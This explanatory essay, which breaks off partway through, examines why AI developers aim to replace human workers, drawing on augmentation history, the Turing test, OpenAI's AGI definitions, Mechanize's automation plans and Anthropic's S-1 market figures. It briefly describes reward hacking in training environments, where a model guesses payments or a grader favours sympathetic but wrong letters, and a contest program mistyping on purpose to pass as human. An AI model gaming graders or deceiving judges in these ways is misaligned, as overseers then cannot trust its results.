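# Why machines are built to compete with human intelligence: the motives for making AI a substitute for people

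## Substitute or tool: the distinction and where it came from

Developers can build artificial intelligence (AI) to do a person's work or to help the person do it better. Economists call a machine that takes a worker's place a substitute for labour, and one that makes the worker's own work more valuable a complement to it. The distinction is older than computers, but it matters more now because OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has defined its goal as a system that could do most paid work better than people. People disagree about why developers, their funders and their customers want such systems.

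An insurance company could use a language model, a program that reads and writes text, in two ways. A clerk could decide each claim and have the model draft the letter to the customer. Or the company could connect the model to its policy records and payment system, so that the model reads the claim, checks it against the policy and pays without a clerk seeing it. Real insurers use both arrangements and others in between. At Allstate, 23,000 representatives handle about 50,000 customer messages a day, and OpenAI's GPT models write most of them, according to InvestmentNews's *Our insurance AI is nicer than our agents, Allstate says*. The representatives check the emails for accuracy but are "not writing them anymore", says the company's chief information officer, quoted in Futurism's *Denied by an Algorithm*. Travelers has a voice assistant, also running on OpenAI models, that answers calls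 about car-damage claims. It takes the caller from first questions to the submission of the claim, which is settled later, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Claim Assistant Now Taking Auto Damage Claims Calls at Travelers* (2026). Lemonade's bot approves and pays simple property claims in under three seconds with no human review, if Metavert's *AI Agents for Insurance* is correct.

A task is a unit of work, such as writing a letter or deciding whether an insurance policy covers a dented door. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine may take over only some of them. *The Turing Trap* (2022), by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, gives the example of radiologists. Software may read mammograms better than a person does, but an American database of occupations lists twenty-six other tasks for the job, including comforting worried patients.

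A machine is a substitute in a given task if using more of it lowers the demand for people to do that task, and a complement if using more of it raises the demand for a person's own work. Brynjolfsson's example of a complement is the jet engine. It let each pilot carry passengers much further in an hour, and air travel grew so much that airlines ended up with more pilots. Automation means using a machine to take over a task, while augmentation means using it to help a person who keeps the task. Both can happen in one job. Allstate has automated the writing of its representatives' emails, which may or may not make the rest of their work more valuable. The company told reporters that it expected no layoffs.

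A tool answers or computes when a person asks and leaves the action to that person, whereas an agent pursues a goal over many steps and acts on its own. The clerk's drafting program is a tool, and the program that pays claims is an agent. A tool can replace human work as well as complement it. Spreadsheets, for example, took over arithmetic that bookkeepers once did by hand.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Some researchers doubt that there is a single human level of intelligence. Brynjolfsson points out that a pocket calculator multiplies better than any person and that a chimpanzee can have better short-term memory than a human.

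### Aim, design and use

A developer's aim, a product's design and a buyer's use of it can all differ. The insurer Allianz designed its Insurance Copilot to help staff with complex car claims in Austria, then found them using it for simple tasks like drafting emails. The gap between OpenAI's stated aim and its customers' habits is wider. Ronnie Chatterji, the company's chief economist, said in UNSW BusinessThink's *AI won't take your job (yet)* that most people use ChatGPT to complement their existing work, not to substitute for it. He was describing OpenAI's own data on people who open ChatGPT to get something done. If an insurer built a telephone assistant on OpenAI's models, those data would not include it, because the worker whose calls it takes never types a prompt.

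A system's design limits what a buyer can do with it. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan, an economist and a computer scientist who want more research on augmentation, describe the usual design as delegation. A person tells the agent what to do, walks away and comes back to verify the result. Many systems that keep a "human in the loop" work the same way, involving the person at the start and again at the end. Allstate's representatives, for example, check emails after a model has written them. Collaboration would need agents engineered differently, to show their sources and intermediate steps, answer fast enough for a conversation, and let a person steer them while they work.

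Unger and Narayanan illustrate the point with programming. Coding agents write source code, which a programmer can read and change. If developers had instead trained them to produce finished binaries, which computers can run but people cannot easily read, programmers could only have accepted or rejected the result. Unger and Narayanan think that the same capability would then have replaced programmers instead of amplifying their work. The argument is hypothetical, but it shows that a developer can push buyers towards substitution without intending to. It is therefore hard to infer what an AI laboratory wanted from a layoff at an insurer, or to predict what insurers will do from a laboratory's mission statement.

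### Two early programmes

The ambition to match human intelligence is as old as AI research. In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote that he hoped machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields. Nils Nilsson, a later AI researcher whom Brynjolfsson quotes, argued that real human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay.

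The other early programme aimed to extend human intelligence. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) started from his own attempt to track what he did during working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking for information, calculating, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant how to plot them. Once he needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures and then a few seconds finding the answer. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he often picked problems by whether the clerical work was feasible. He acknowledged that his sample of one was inadequate.

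Licklider derived a division of labour from it. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with rare events that nobody had planned for. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, draw the graphs and do the other routine work between decisions. He contrasted this partnership with existing automation. In some large computer-centred systems, he wrote, the remaining operators were "there more to help than to be helped", doing whatever the engineers had failed to automate.

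Yet Licklider thought symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm", and he conceded the distant future of thinking to machines alone. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider allowed 5 years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. His argument for augmentation was therefore partly about timing, and it gave no reason to keep people in the partnership once a machine could do better without them.

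Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wrote *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) for the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. The report defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person together with physical equipment, language and working methods. He set no end date for this work and expected gains to continue until every discipline that could contribute had come to a standstill.

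His example is an architect working at a screen about three feet on a side. The architect calls up a view of a steep site, tries out an excavation, specifies a six-inch floor and twelve-inch walls, and moves the whole structure about five feet. The architect makes every decision, while the computer redraws the view after each change and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

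Whether a computer counts as a tool or a substitute depends on whose work one looks at. Engelbart calls the computer the architect's "clerk", but in 1962 human clerks and drafting assistants did much of the work he gives it, just as Licklider's assistant plotted his graphs. The machine that augments the architect also automates the assistant's tasks.

The two programmes were not opposed. Licklider counted himself among the enthusiasts for artificial intelligence. In an earlier plan, printed with his *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*, Engelbart called AI research perhaps the most useful guide for his own early work. Unger and Narayanan place their proposals in the same tradition, which survived in the study of human-computer interaction, and they call it a minority position today.

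### OpenAI's definition of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The wording leans towards substitution, since it describes an agent and compares it with people at paid work. Software that doubled every worker's output but still needed the worker would not qualify. Nilsson had treated the automation of paid tasks as a consequence of human-level AI, whereas the Charter made it the test. But the definition concerns what a system can do, so a customer could still use a system that met it as a tool.

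OpenAI has defined AGI in more than one way. In 2024 its website also carried *Our vision for the future of AGI*, which defined AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", a definition that does not mention work. The Charter and its definition were still on the site in August 2026, but the company's newer statements leave the definition out. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a list of five principles from OpenAI's chief executive, keeps the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but does not define AGI. A little over five weeks later, OpenAI (2026) introduced its public policy agenda by saying that those five principles guide its work.

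Other documents from 2026 conflict more directly with the Charter's wording. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist wrote, "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). The sentence rules out less than it seems to, because the Charter refers to most work, not all of it. The same plan lists an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals, though one that stays steerable and works alongside OpenAI's staff. Later that year, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far machine intelligence should exceed that of people. It suggested measuring this with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations.

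OpenAI has also raised the standard of comparison. According to Business Chief's *Why OpenAI thinks AI Investment Could Reshape the Economy*, the company's 2026 policy paper takes superintelligence to mean systems that outperform even the most capable people working with AI. Adding a person to a machine that met this standard across the board would no longer improve the result, so such a machine would end the interim that Licklider described. OpenAI had not taken down the Charter's definition by August 2026, but the company's leaders no longer use it when they explain what they are building.

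### How anyone can know a motive

Outsiders have to infer motives from evidence such as what developers tell the public, what they tell investors, what they spend money on and what they decline to build.

Public statements about AI's purpose are easy to make, and they change. Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot*, by the economist Noah Smith, traces Altman's shift from a 2014 warning about "a new idle class" to a recent declaration that the purpose of AI is not to take people's jobs. Smith sees the shift as more evolution than revolution, but the two statements would support opposite conclusions about motive. A single statement can also support both. New India Abroad's *AI a ‘complement’ not ‘replacement’* reported Chatterji as saying that AI's brightest future was as a tool to make people better at what they do and as a substitute for work they do not want to do.

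Views that people leave unstated are even harder to interpret. In *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI employee, giving personal views, describes a common but mostly unspoken expectation in the technology industry that companies will run almost without human labour and that competition will push their owners to give up control. This account deserves some weight because it comes from inside the industry, but it is hard to check because an unspoken consensus leaves few documents.

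Statements to investors carry more legal risk than blog posts, though a company raising money also has reason to exaggerate. Spending is better evidence than either if the money buys something specific. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* describes a cycle in which better models open up new work and the revenue pays for further research. Spending on a better general model is weak evidence, because the model will improve both the clerk's drafting program and the claims agent.

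Unger and Narayanan report a narrower and more revealing kind of purchase, a "quiet gold rush" for records of how people carry out their jobs step by step. The company Mercor exists to collect such records. They write that Meta studies its own employees "the better to replace them". This is their interpretation of Meta's purpose, and they add that the same records could train agents that show their working to a human partner.

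A developer's refusal can be the most telling evidence, because the developer gives something up. In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and start assisting it. Altman's 2026 principles mention working with other AGI efforts but do not repeat the promise. OpenAI later said that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, and cited a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. These commitments concern safety and control, and none of them is a refusal to build a product because it would take over somebody's job.

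### The rival explanations

Some accounts give a scientific motive. Researchers copy human abilities to understand the mind, and because matching it has been the field's ambition since Turing. Other accounts cite money, describing the world's wage bill, the total that employers pay workers in a year, as the largest market a software company could enter. Brynjolfsson argues that skewed incentives lead technologists, managers and lawmakers to favour replacement even where augmentation would create more value. A more political explanation is that employers buy machines partly to control how work gets done. Armed forces want weapons and systems that react faster, reach further and need fewer people. The newest explanation is that AI companies hope to automate their own research before their competitors do.

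## The scientific motive: understanding the mind and matching it

Some researchers build machines with human abilities because they want to know how people think. In a memoir of Allen Newell for the National Academy of Sciences (2024), Herbert Simon listed four questions that have long obsessed people: the nature of matter, the origins of the universe, the nature of life and the workings of the mind. He wrote that Newell, his colleague and one of the founders of AI research, chose the fourth as his life's work. Even Brynjolfsson, who thinks human-like AI could become an economic trap, counts a better understanding of our own minds as perhaps its most profound benefit.

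The scientific case for building a mind is that nobody fully understands an ability until they can say how to construct it. A psychologist can write that someone solved a puzzle by "insight" without explaining how, but a programmer who wants a computer to solve it has to specify every step, because the program will fail wherever one is missing. A working program shows that its steps are at least sufficient for the task. When a program fails, the programmer has found a gap that could have gone unnoticed in a theory written in words.

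### Programs as theories of thinking

The researchers who named artificial intelligence began from a strong version of this idea. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) worked from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They proposed a two-month study by ten men, and hoped to make machines use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve problems "now reserved for humans".

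One of the four proposers, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, had both a practical and a scientific interest in the project. According to his biography in the proposal, he had worked on getting machines to do tasks that previously only people could do. He had also simulated networks of nerve cells, mainly to test theories in neurophysiology.

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, put the idea into practice with the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in elementary symbolic logic. They held that a program describes a person's problem solving the way a differential equation describes an electrical circuit. They did not compare the computer's circuits with the brain.

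They gave the program the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, a classic of modern logic, and asked it to prove the first 52 theorems of the second chapter in order. Once it had proved a theorem, it could use it in later proofs. It proved 38 of them, about half in less than a minute each. The experimenters then erased the proved theorems from its memory and asked it to prove a later theorem again. It had first proved this theorem in about ten seconds, but now it failed. When they restored a single earlier theorem as a hint, it succeeded after fifteen minutes. Newell and his co-authors wrote that people in a laboratory depend on hints and on the order of problems in the same way.

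They put even more weight on the fact that the program worked at all, because no other theory of how people find proofs had mechanisms that could be shown to be sufficient. They knew the usual warning that two things can perform the same function by different processes. But the only other fully specified method was to search every possibility, which would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

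This argument was stronger in 1958 than it is now. Computers today can find proofs by several methods, so a program's success no longer suggests that it uses the same method as people. Newell and colleagues admitted that they had built the Logic Theorist to prove theorems, without fitting it to data about people. To test it as a theory of human thinking, they proposed having it print the subproblems it worked on and the methods it tried, then comparing the printout with what a person says while thinking aloud.

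Newell and Simon made that comparison with their next program, the General Problem Solver. In 1961 they set a record of its steps beside a transcript of a student working on a logic problem. Many of the steps matched. But at one point the student realised he should have applied a rule to only one side of the expression, and went back to do so. The program had no way to reconsider a step it had taken. In later work they left out of their programs anything that people cannot do, such as very rapid arithmetic, and changed a program where it behaved differently from a person.

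The scientific case is weaker for machines that learn. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, expected the teacher of such a machine to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it. He estimated that sixty people would need fifty years to program an adult mind directly, based on his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, so he suggested programming something like a child's mind and educating it. The teacher would use reward and punishment signals and a language for giving orders, because rewards and punishments alone convey so little information. Turing had tried to teach one such machine but did not consider the experiment a real success.

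Researchers can therefore build a learning machine that matches a mind without understanding how the mind works. John McCarthy, the first-named author of the Dartmouth proposal, later made this point in favour of programming with explicit logic. If that approach reached human level, he argued, researchers would understand how to represent the information an intelligent system needs, whereas a learning or evolutionary system might reach the same level "without the understanding".

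Developers train today's language models on text without first writing down a theory of thought, so building a model is not enough to explain how it works. The explanation has to come from studying the model afterwards. Researchers can do this in ways that nobody can study a living brain, by recording every internal value or by changing one part and running the model again.

### How people became the yardstick

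Turing also gave the field its most famous human standard, the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He preferred this question to "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. To pass as human, a machine has to be slow and sometimes wrong. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621 instead of the correct total, 105721.

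Turing gave few reasons for wanting such a machine. He closed his paper hoping that machines would compete with people, but added only suggestions about where to start, such as chess, or good sense organs and lessons in English. His doctoral student Robin Gandy remembered the paper as partly propaganda, written quickly and with relish, according to Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*. Later readers took it more literally. Blay Whitby, in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, points out that Turing always wrote of a "game" and that commentators changed it to a "test". He thinks this turned a suggestion into something closer to a definition of intelligence.

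In 2005 Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) quotes. To pass, AI programs would need at least the potential to automate economically important jobs completely, whether or not any employer used them. In a passage reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, Nilsson explained that he would measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do. The sample occupations in his lecture slides include receptionist, housekeeping cleaner, financial examiner and computer programmer.

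Nilsson's employment test moved the standard from behaving like a person to being able to take a person's place at work. The test has practical advantages, since it can measure partial progress and covers physical skills that typed conversation cannot reveal. But it is a poor test of a theory of the mind, because a machine that did a financial examiner's job in a wholly inhuman way would still pass.

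Nilsson openly preferred "strong AI", which aims to automate every task that people can perform, to "weak AI", which aims only to help people. He wrote in *The Future of Work* that he had concentrated on the strong kind, and elsewhere he complained that conservatism among researchers had pushed the field towards the weak kind. Brynjolfsson suspects that the names helped attract talented people to strong AI.

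Developers now routinely report a model's score next to a human baseline, the score of ordinary people or experts on the same test. The comparison is easy to make and understand, but it can mislead. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, warns that examiners designed human tests to distinguish between people. Such a test can leave out abilities that every human candidate has and a machine may lack. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on a benchmark of professional work while the economic effects of AI remained muted.

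Comparing an AI system's performance with people's is also weak evidence that its developers want to replace anyone. A company making a tool for radiologists would want to know whether the tool found tumours better than they did, even if the company never intended it to work alone.

### Testing people and machines together

In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that these comparisons influence what researchers build. They call testing a machine alone against a person alone the "Replacement Paradigm". They argue that it rewards confident answers and gives researchers little reason to build systems that ask good questions, admit uncertainty or teach their users.

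They would add tests of how much more people achieve with the system than without it. Evaluators would score the quality and speed of the joint work, how much mental effort it took, what the person learned, and whether the person relied on the machine when they should have. They would also measure the collaboration itself, including how much communication it required and how well the partners recovered from misunderstandings.

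For a first benchmark, they suggest real software problems from open-source projects. Some programmers would work alone and others with an AI system, either collaborating live or handing work back and forth. The AI system would also work alone. Before and after the session, the programmers would solve a separate set of problems without help, to test whether working with the AI system had improved their own skills.

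Kulveit and his co-authors rely on other researchers' studies and ran no experiment of their own. Their most direct evidence comes from Bansal and colleagues, who found in 2021 that improving a model's accuracy when it works alone can make a team of a person and the model perform worse, because people struggle to predict how a very complex model will behave. In Chen and Chan's study of creative work with language models, which Kulveit and his co-authors also cite, non-experts came closer to expert quality when the model commented on their drafts, but experts did worse when it wrote the main content for them. Schmutz and colleagues found that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust.

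These studies give good reason to measure teams separately, because a solo score does not reliably predict a team's score. They do not show that a new benchmark would change what companies sell. A research group competing for a leaderboard position would probably respond to one, but an insurer choosing a claims agent would care more about the cost of settling a claim.

Tests with people are also slow and expensive. Kulveit and colleagues would use simulated people for early rounds, but they concede that current simulations probably understate fatigue, bias and the variety of real users. They would also keep tests of AI working alone, which systems such as self-driving cars clearly need.

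### Birds and aeroplanes

*Turing Test Considered Harmful* (Hayes and Ford, 1995) rejected the human standard more completely. It compared attempts to meet that standard to the long effort to build flying machines that resembled birds. Inventors had attached beaks and flapping wings. Progress came when engineers set functional goals and pursued them by any means available. The Wright brothers treated lift, stability and the ratio of power to weight as separate problems, and solved them with devices that no bird has. People could recognise the principle of the aerofoil in a gull's wing only after experiments with artificial flyers had revealed it.

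Hayes and Ford argued that the imitation game was also a bad experiment. It tries to show that two players do not differ, so a pass could always mean that the judge had asked the wrong questions. To pass, a machine would have to be an "artificial con artist", skilled at hiding its inhuman talents. In the Loebner competition, a contest based on Turing's game, the winning program sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then backspaced to correct it. Some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-constructed paragraphs.

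Hayes and Ford also disputed the purpose of building machines to match people. They wrote that there was "no shortage of humans" and that people already had reliable ways of producing more. They wanted machines that amplified human thought as hydraulic power amplifies muscle. Many AI programs were useful because they were not like people, yet researchers and customers dismissed them as failures because they worked only in their intended field.

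Turing had anticipated part of this. He called it a very strong objection that a machine might think quite unlike a person and so fail the game, but replied that nobody need be troubled by the objection if a machine did play the game well. He was offering the game as a sufficient sign of intelligence, not a necessary one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended it as a quick way of checking many abilities at once, since a machine could hardly get through unrestricted questioning without them. Cohen (2005) takes up that defence in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* and asks what kind of test would help researchers make progress.

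Hayes and Ford conceded that copying birds made sense while people knew almost nothing about flight, because nobody could tell which features mattered. The best reply to them is that researchers still have no theory of general intelligence as well established as aerodynamics. Engineers could also check whether a machine flew without comparing it to a bird, but researchers have no equally clear measure of general intelligence, so people remain the only agreed example of it.

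Imitation has also worked better than Hayes and Ford expected. They thought human conversation might always be beyond computers, but language models now converse fluently, largely because their developers trained them to predict text people had written. The developers copied human output without copying the brain. This success supports imitation as a method, but it does not explain why anyone would want a machine that could pass for a person.

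### Machines as successors

Some researchers aim to make a successor to humanity. Hayes and Ford thought that an ancient wish to make something come alive, familiar from the Golem legend and *Frankenstein*, had almost certainly helped motivate early AI projects.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the idea its best-known modern form in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years and regarded them as humanity's offspring, descended from its culture instead of its genes. He thought people would benefit from the robots' labour for a time, but that the robots would eventually pursue their own interests and humanity would fade away, as ageing parents do. He also imagined that some people might join the machines by having a robot surgeon copy their brains into a computer layer by layer.

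Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole or can impose a common plan on it, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He therefore considered succession by digital intelligence or augmented humans inevitable.

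Sutton also welcomed it. People reproduce without understanding how their children's minds work, whereas designers could understand and improve the minds they made. He saw this shift from reproduction to design as a great transition in the history of the universe and thought people could choose to be proud of it.

Moravec's comparison with children depends on whether the successors would be conscious, as children are. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a possible future with extraordinary wealth and technology but no conscious beings left to enjoy it, and likened it to a Disneyland without children. Even if every step of Sutton's argument were correct, it would show only that succession was coming, and people try to delay or prevent many things they expect to happen.

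Evidence of how many people in AI share this view is mostly anecdotal. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalled a party where Elon Musk argued with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Page defended digital life as the next step in cosmic evolution and accused Musk of being "speciesist". Sutton and Page are both prominent enough to show that the view is not confined to the margins of the field. OpenAI's stated mission, by contrast, is to make AGI benefit all of humanity, which requires humanity to survive. Some of its staff may privately disagree, but there is little evidence that succession is a common reason for building AI.

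### From a model of the mind to a worker

A scientist can build a model of the mind without intending to sell it as a substitute for workers. Nobody built the Logic Theorist to replace logicians, and Newell and Simon's rule against superhuman arithmetic would ruin a commercial product. A psychologist wants the program to get stuck where people do, which a business such as an insurer would want to avoid. Hayes and Ford thought that a truly human-like program would be "nearly useless".

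Scientific curiosity helps explain why researchers chose human abilities as their target, but it explains much less about why a company would want to build a system that exceeds those abilities, run many copies of it and connect them to a payment system.

Nilsson held both the scientific and the practical ambition. In a paper from the 1980s, he argued that most people would rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs, so "we ought to greet the work-eliminating consequences of AI enthusiastically". By the time he wrote *The Future of Work*, he expected lasting unemployment and was unsure how society would share the proceeds. He wrote that many researchers still wanted human-level AI, but that the decision to substitute it for workers lay with business people, who would "not hesitate" to do so when the workers cost more.

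Even that substitution need not harm workers overall. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue in *The Turing Transformation* that when AI takes over one task, it can make many workers' skills more valuable and let more people do the remaining tasks. Whether this happens depends on which tasks employers automate and what else the jobs involve, and researchers don't determine either by choosing human performance as a benchmark.

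The Dartmouth researchers could pursue their curiosity with ten men and a summer. Companies that build large AI systems need far more money, and most of their investors expect a return. Hayes and Ford asked why anyone would want a machine that could pass for a person. A scientist could have answered that building one might show how people think, while an employer might have answered that people are plentiful but have to be paid.

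## The economic motive: the world's wage bill

Wages are the largest cost in the economy, so a machine that could do paid work would have the largest possible market. A company that sells software to an insurer competes for the insurer's software budget. If it could sell a machine that settles claims without a clerk, it could also compete for the claims department's payroll. The research firm Gartner put the world's spending on software at about $1.2 trillion in 2025. World output that year was $118 trillion, according to World Bank figures in Mint, and the International Labour Organization estimates that a little over half of output goes to workers. On those numbers, the wage bill is about fifty times as large as the software market.

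### Mechanize and full automation

Few companies have stated this motive as openly as Mechanize, an American start-up. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded it in April 2025 to enable the "full automation of the economy". All three came from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. At the launch, they presented the total earnings of workers as the company's potential market, which they estimated at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. The world figure fits the International Labour Organization's estimate. The American figure looks high unless it includes the self-employed, since US employees received roughly $15 trillion in pay and benefits in 2024.

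The founders also argue that automation would make people much richer. A country can build factories and offices faster than it can raise and train people to work in them, so a shortage of workers limits growth. If machines could do the work, their owners could spend the profits on more machine workers, which would earn more profits to reinvest. Erdil and Besiroglu examined this argument in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) and concluded that growth many times faster than today's was plausible, but that nobody could yet be confident of it.

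Besiroglu told the news site TechCrunch that wages might rise, because people would become more valuable in the roles that AI could not fill. Even if wages fell, he said, people would still have income from rents, dividends and government welfare.

But wages can rise this way only while there are jobs machines can't do, and a company that wants to automate the whole economy does not intend to leave any. Rents and dividends go mainly to people who already own property and shares. Everyone else would depend on welfare, and therefore on a government able to tax the machines' owners. By Mechanize's estimate, workers outside the United States earn about $42 trillion of the world's $60 trillion in wages. If American companies owned most of the machines, those workers' governments might struggle to collect the tax.

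The launch drew immediate protest, much of it on social media. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, agreed that automating most labour would be a giant prize for companies, but thought it would be a huge loss for most people. Other critics complained that Epoch's research had ended up helping people who wanted to speed up automation. The founders have since argued that full automation is inevitable, but the prize would motivate companies whether or not that is true.

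### Turning a job into training material

Mechanize sells training environments to the laboratories that build AI models. A training environment is a simulated workplace in which a model can practise a job. The company began with environments for software engineering.

A developer would first build a copy of the clerk's workplace, with a policy database, an inbox, a payment system and invented customers. The model could read messages and pay claims there without moving real money, and the developer could reset everything after each attempt.

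The developer would then write tasks for the model. An easy task might be to settle a claim for a dented door. In a harder one, the customer might have sent the wrong photograph, or changed policies a week before the accident. Real jobs are full of such complications, so a developer who wanted to automate the whole job would have to include them.

Each task needs an automatic grader, a program that checks the result. It might search the simulated payment system to see whether the right customer received the right amount. Some work has no single correct result, such as a letter refusing a bereaved customer's claim. The developer might have a second language model mark the letter against a list of criteria.

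The last step is reinforcement learning. Suppose the model attempts the same claim sixteen times and succeeds four times. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average score is 0.25. In a simple version of one common method, each success counts as 0.75 above average and each failure as 0.25 below it. The training software adjusts the model's internal values to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, and repeats this over thousands of tasks. If all sixteen attempts succeed, or all fail, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that claim. The developer therefore has to keep supplying tasks that the model can do only some of the time.

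This kind of training is only as good as the grader. A model that guessed the right payment without reading the policy would score as well as one that did the work properly. A second model used as the grader might score a sympathetic-sounding letter above a correct one.

The usual setup also doesn't include the clerk. The model receives a whole task and a score at the end, which prepares it for the delegation that Unger and Narayanan describe. A developer could add a simulated clerk and reward the model for helping, but simulated people are still poor stand-ins for real ones, as Kulveit and colleagues concede.

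Spending on such environments is therefore better evidence of an interest in automation than spending on a general model. In September 2025 the technology publication The Information reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. TechCrunch reported that Mechanize was already working with Anthropic and was offering engineers $500,000 salaries to build environments. Even so, a customer could use a model trained this way to prepare a settlement and leave the decision to a clerk.

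### What Anthropic and SpaceX told investors

A company selling shares to the American public must normally file a registration statement, often a Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The statement includes a prospectus that describes the business to investors, who can sue if it contains material false statements.

Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026. In the amended version, quoted in Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), the company estimated that knowledge workers' work "represented more than $40 trillion in economic value globally in 2025". Anthropic said that AI could make those workers significantly more productive, and described its "near-term opportunity" as increasing the value of their work and speeding up economic growth.

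The wording describes augmentation, but Anthropic applied it only to the "near-term opportunity" and did not say in that sentence what it expects to sell later.

Anthropic only "effectively suggested" the $40 trillion figure, as Mint put it. The company did not call the figure its total addressable market, which means the maximum revenue available to a company, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026). In August, Nolan's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'* (2026) had reported a figure of $30 trillion.

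Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* compares how companies calculate such markets. The data company Snowflake considered how many customers it could have and how much each might spend. Airbnb estimated its market at $3.4 trillion in 2020 by counting the money people spend on short stays, long stays and experiences. Anthropic started from the value of work that people already do. It also cited a forecast by the research firm IDC that investment in AI would have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031, and said that the impact could be greater. IDC's total covers several years, while the $40 trillion is an annual figure.

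*El negocio que Anthropic promete a sus inversores vale 40 billones*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, interprets the $40 trillion as roughly the combined pay of the world's lawyers, analysts, programmers and other professionals. It argues that an Excel licence was valuable because it made accountants more productive while they kept working and earning, whereas Anthropic's market lies in replacing the worker entirely.

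That interpretation goes further than the quoted sentence. Anthropic wrote of "economic value", which can include an employer's profit from someone's work as well as that person's pay. If the $40 trillion were all pay, knowledge workers would earn two-thirds of what Mechanize estimates all the world's workers earn, which seems too high. Still, Anthropic chose to describe its market as the value of people's work rather than the money businesses spend on software, and investors would almost certainly have noticed how much larger that was.

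SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns his AI business, had made a similar claim in May. It put its addressable market at $28.5 trillion, excluding China and Russia, and called it the largest "in human history". Fortune (2026) reported that space made up only $370 billion of this total and AI $26.5 trillion, including $22.7 trillion for "enterprise applications", or AI products for businesses.

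SpaceX based most of its estimate on projections of the AI market, not on the value of existing work. But $22.7 trillion is about nineteen times what the world spent on software in 2025. Businesses could spend that much on AI only if they cut other costs, of which wages are the largest, or if AI made them enormously more productive. The total does not show which SpaceX expected.

Anthropic kept the $40 trillion figure in its amended filing of 2 November, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The company and its existing shareholders sold $81.3 billion of stock, a record that beat the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The share price rose more than a third on the first day. Investors could have bought the shares without expecting Claude to replace anyone.

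### How much of the wage bill an AI company needs

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, based on the original filing. In the amended filing, Anthropic gave a total of $895.4 billion, including $70 billion due within twelve months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The commitments run until 2045, but nearly $450 billion is due by the end of 2030. Anthropic also expects to spend at least $145 billion on chips from Google and AMD, which is not included in the total, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

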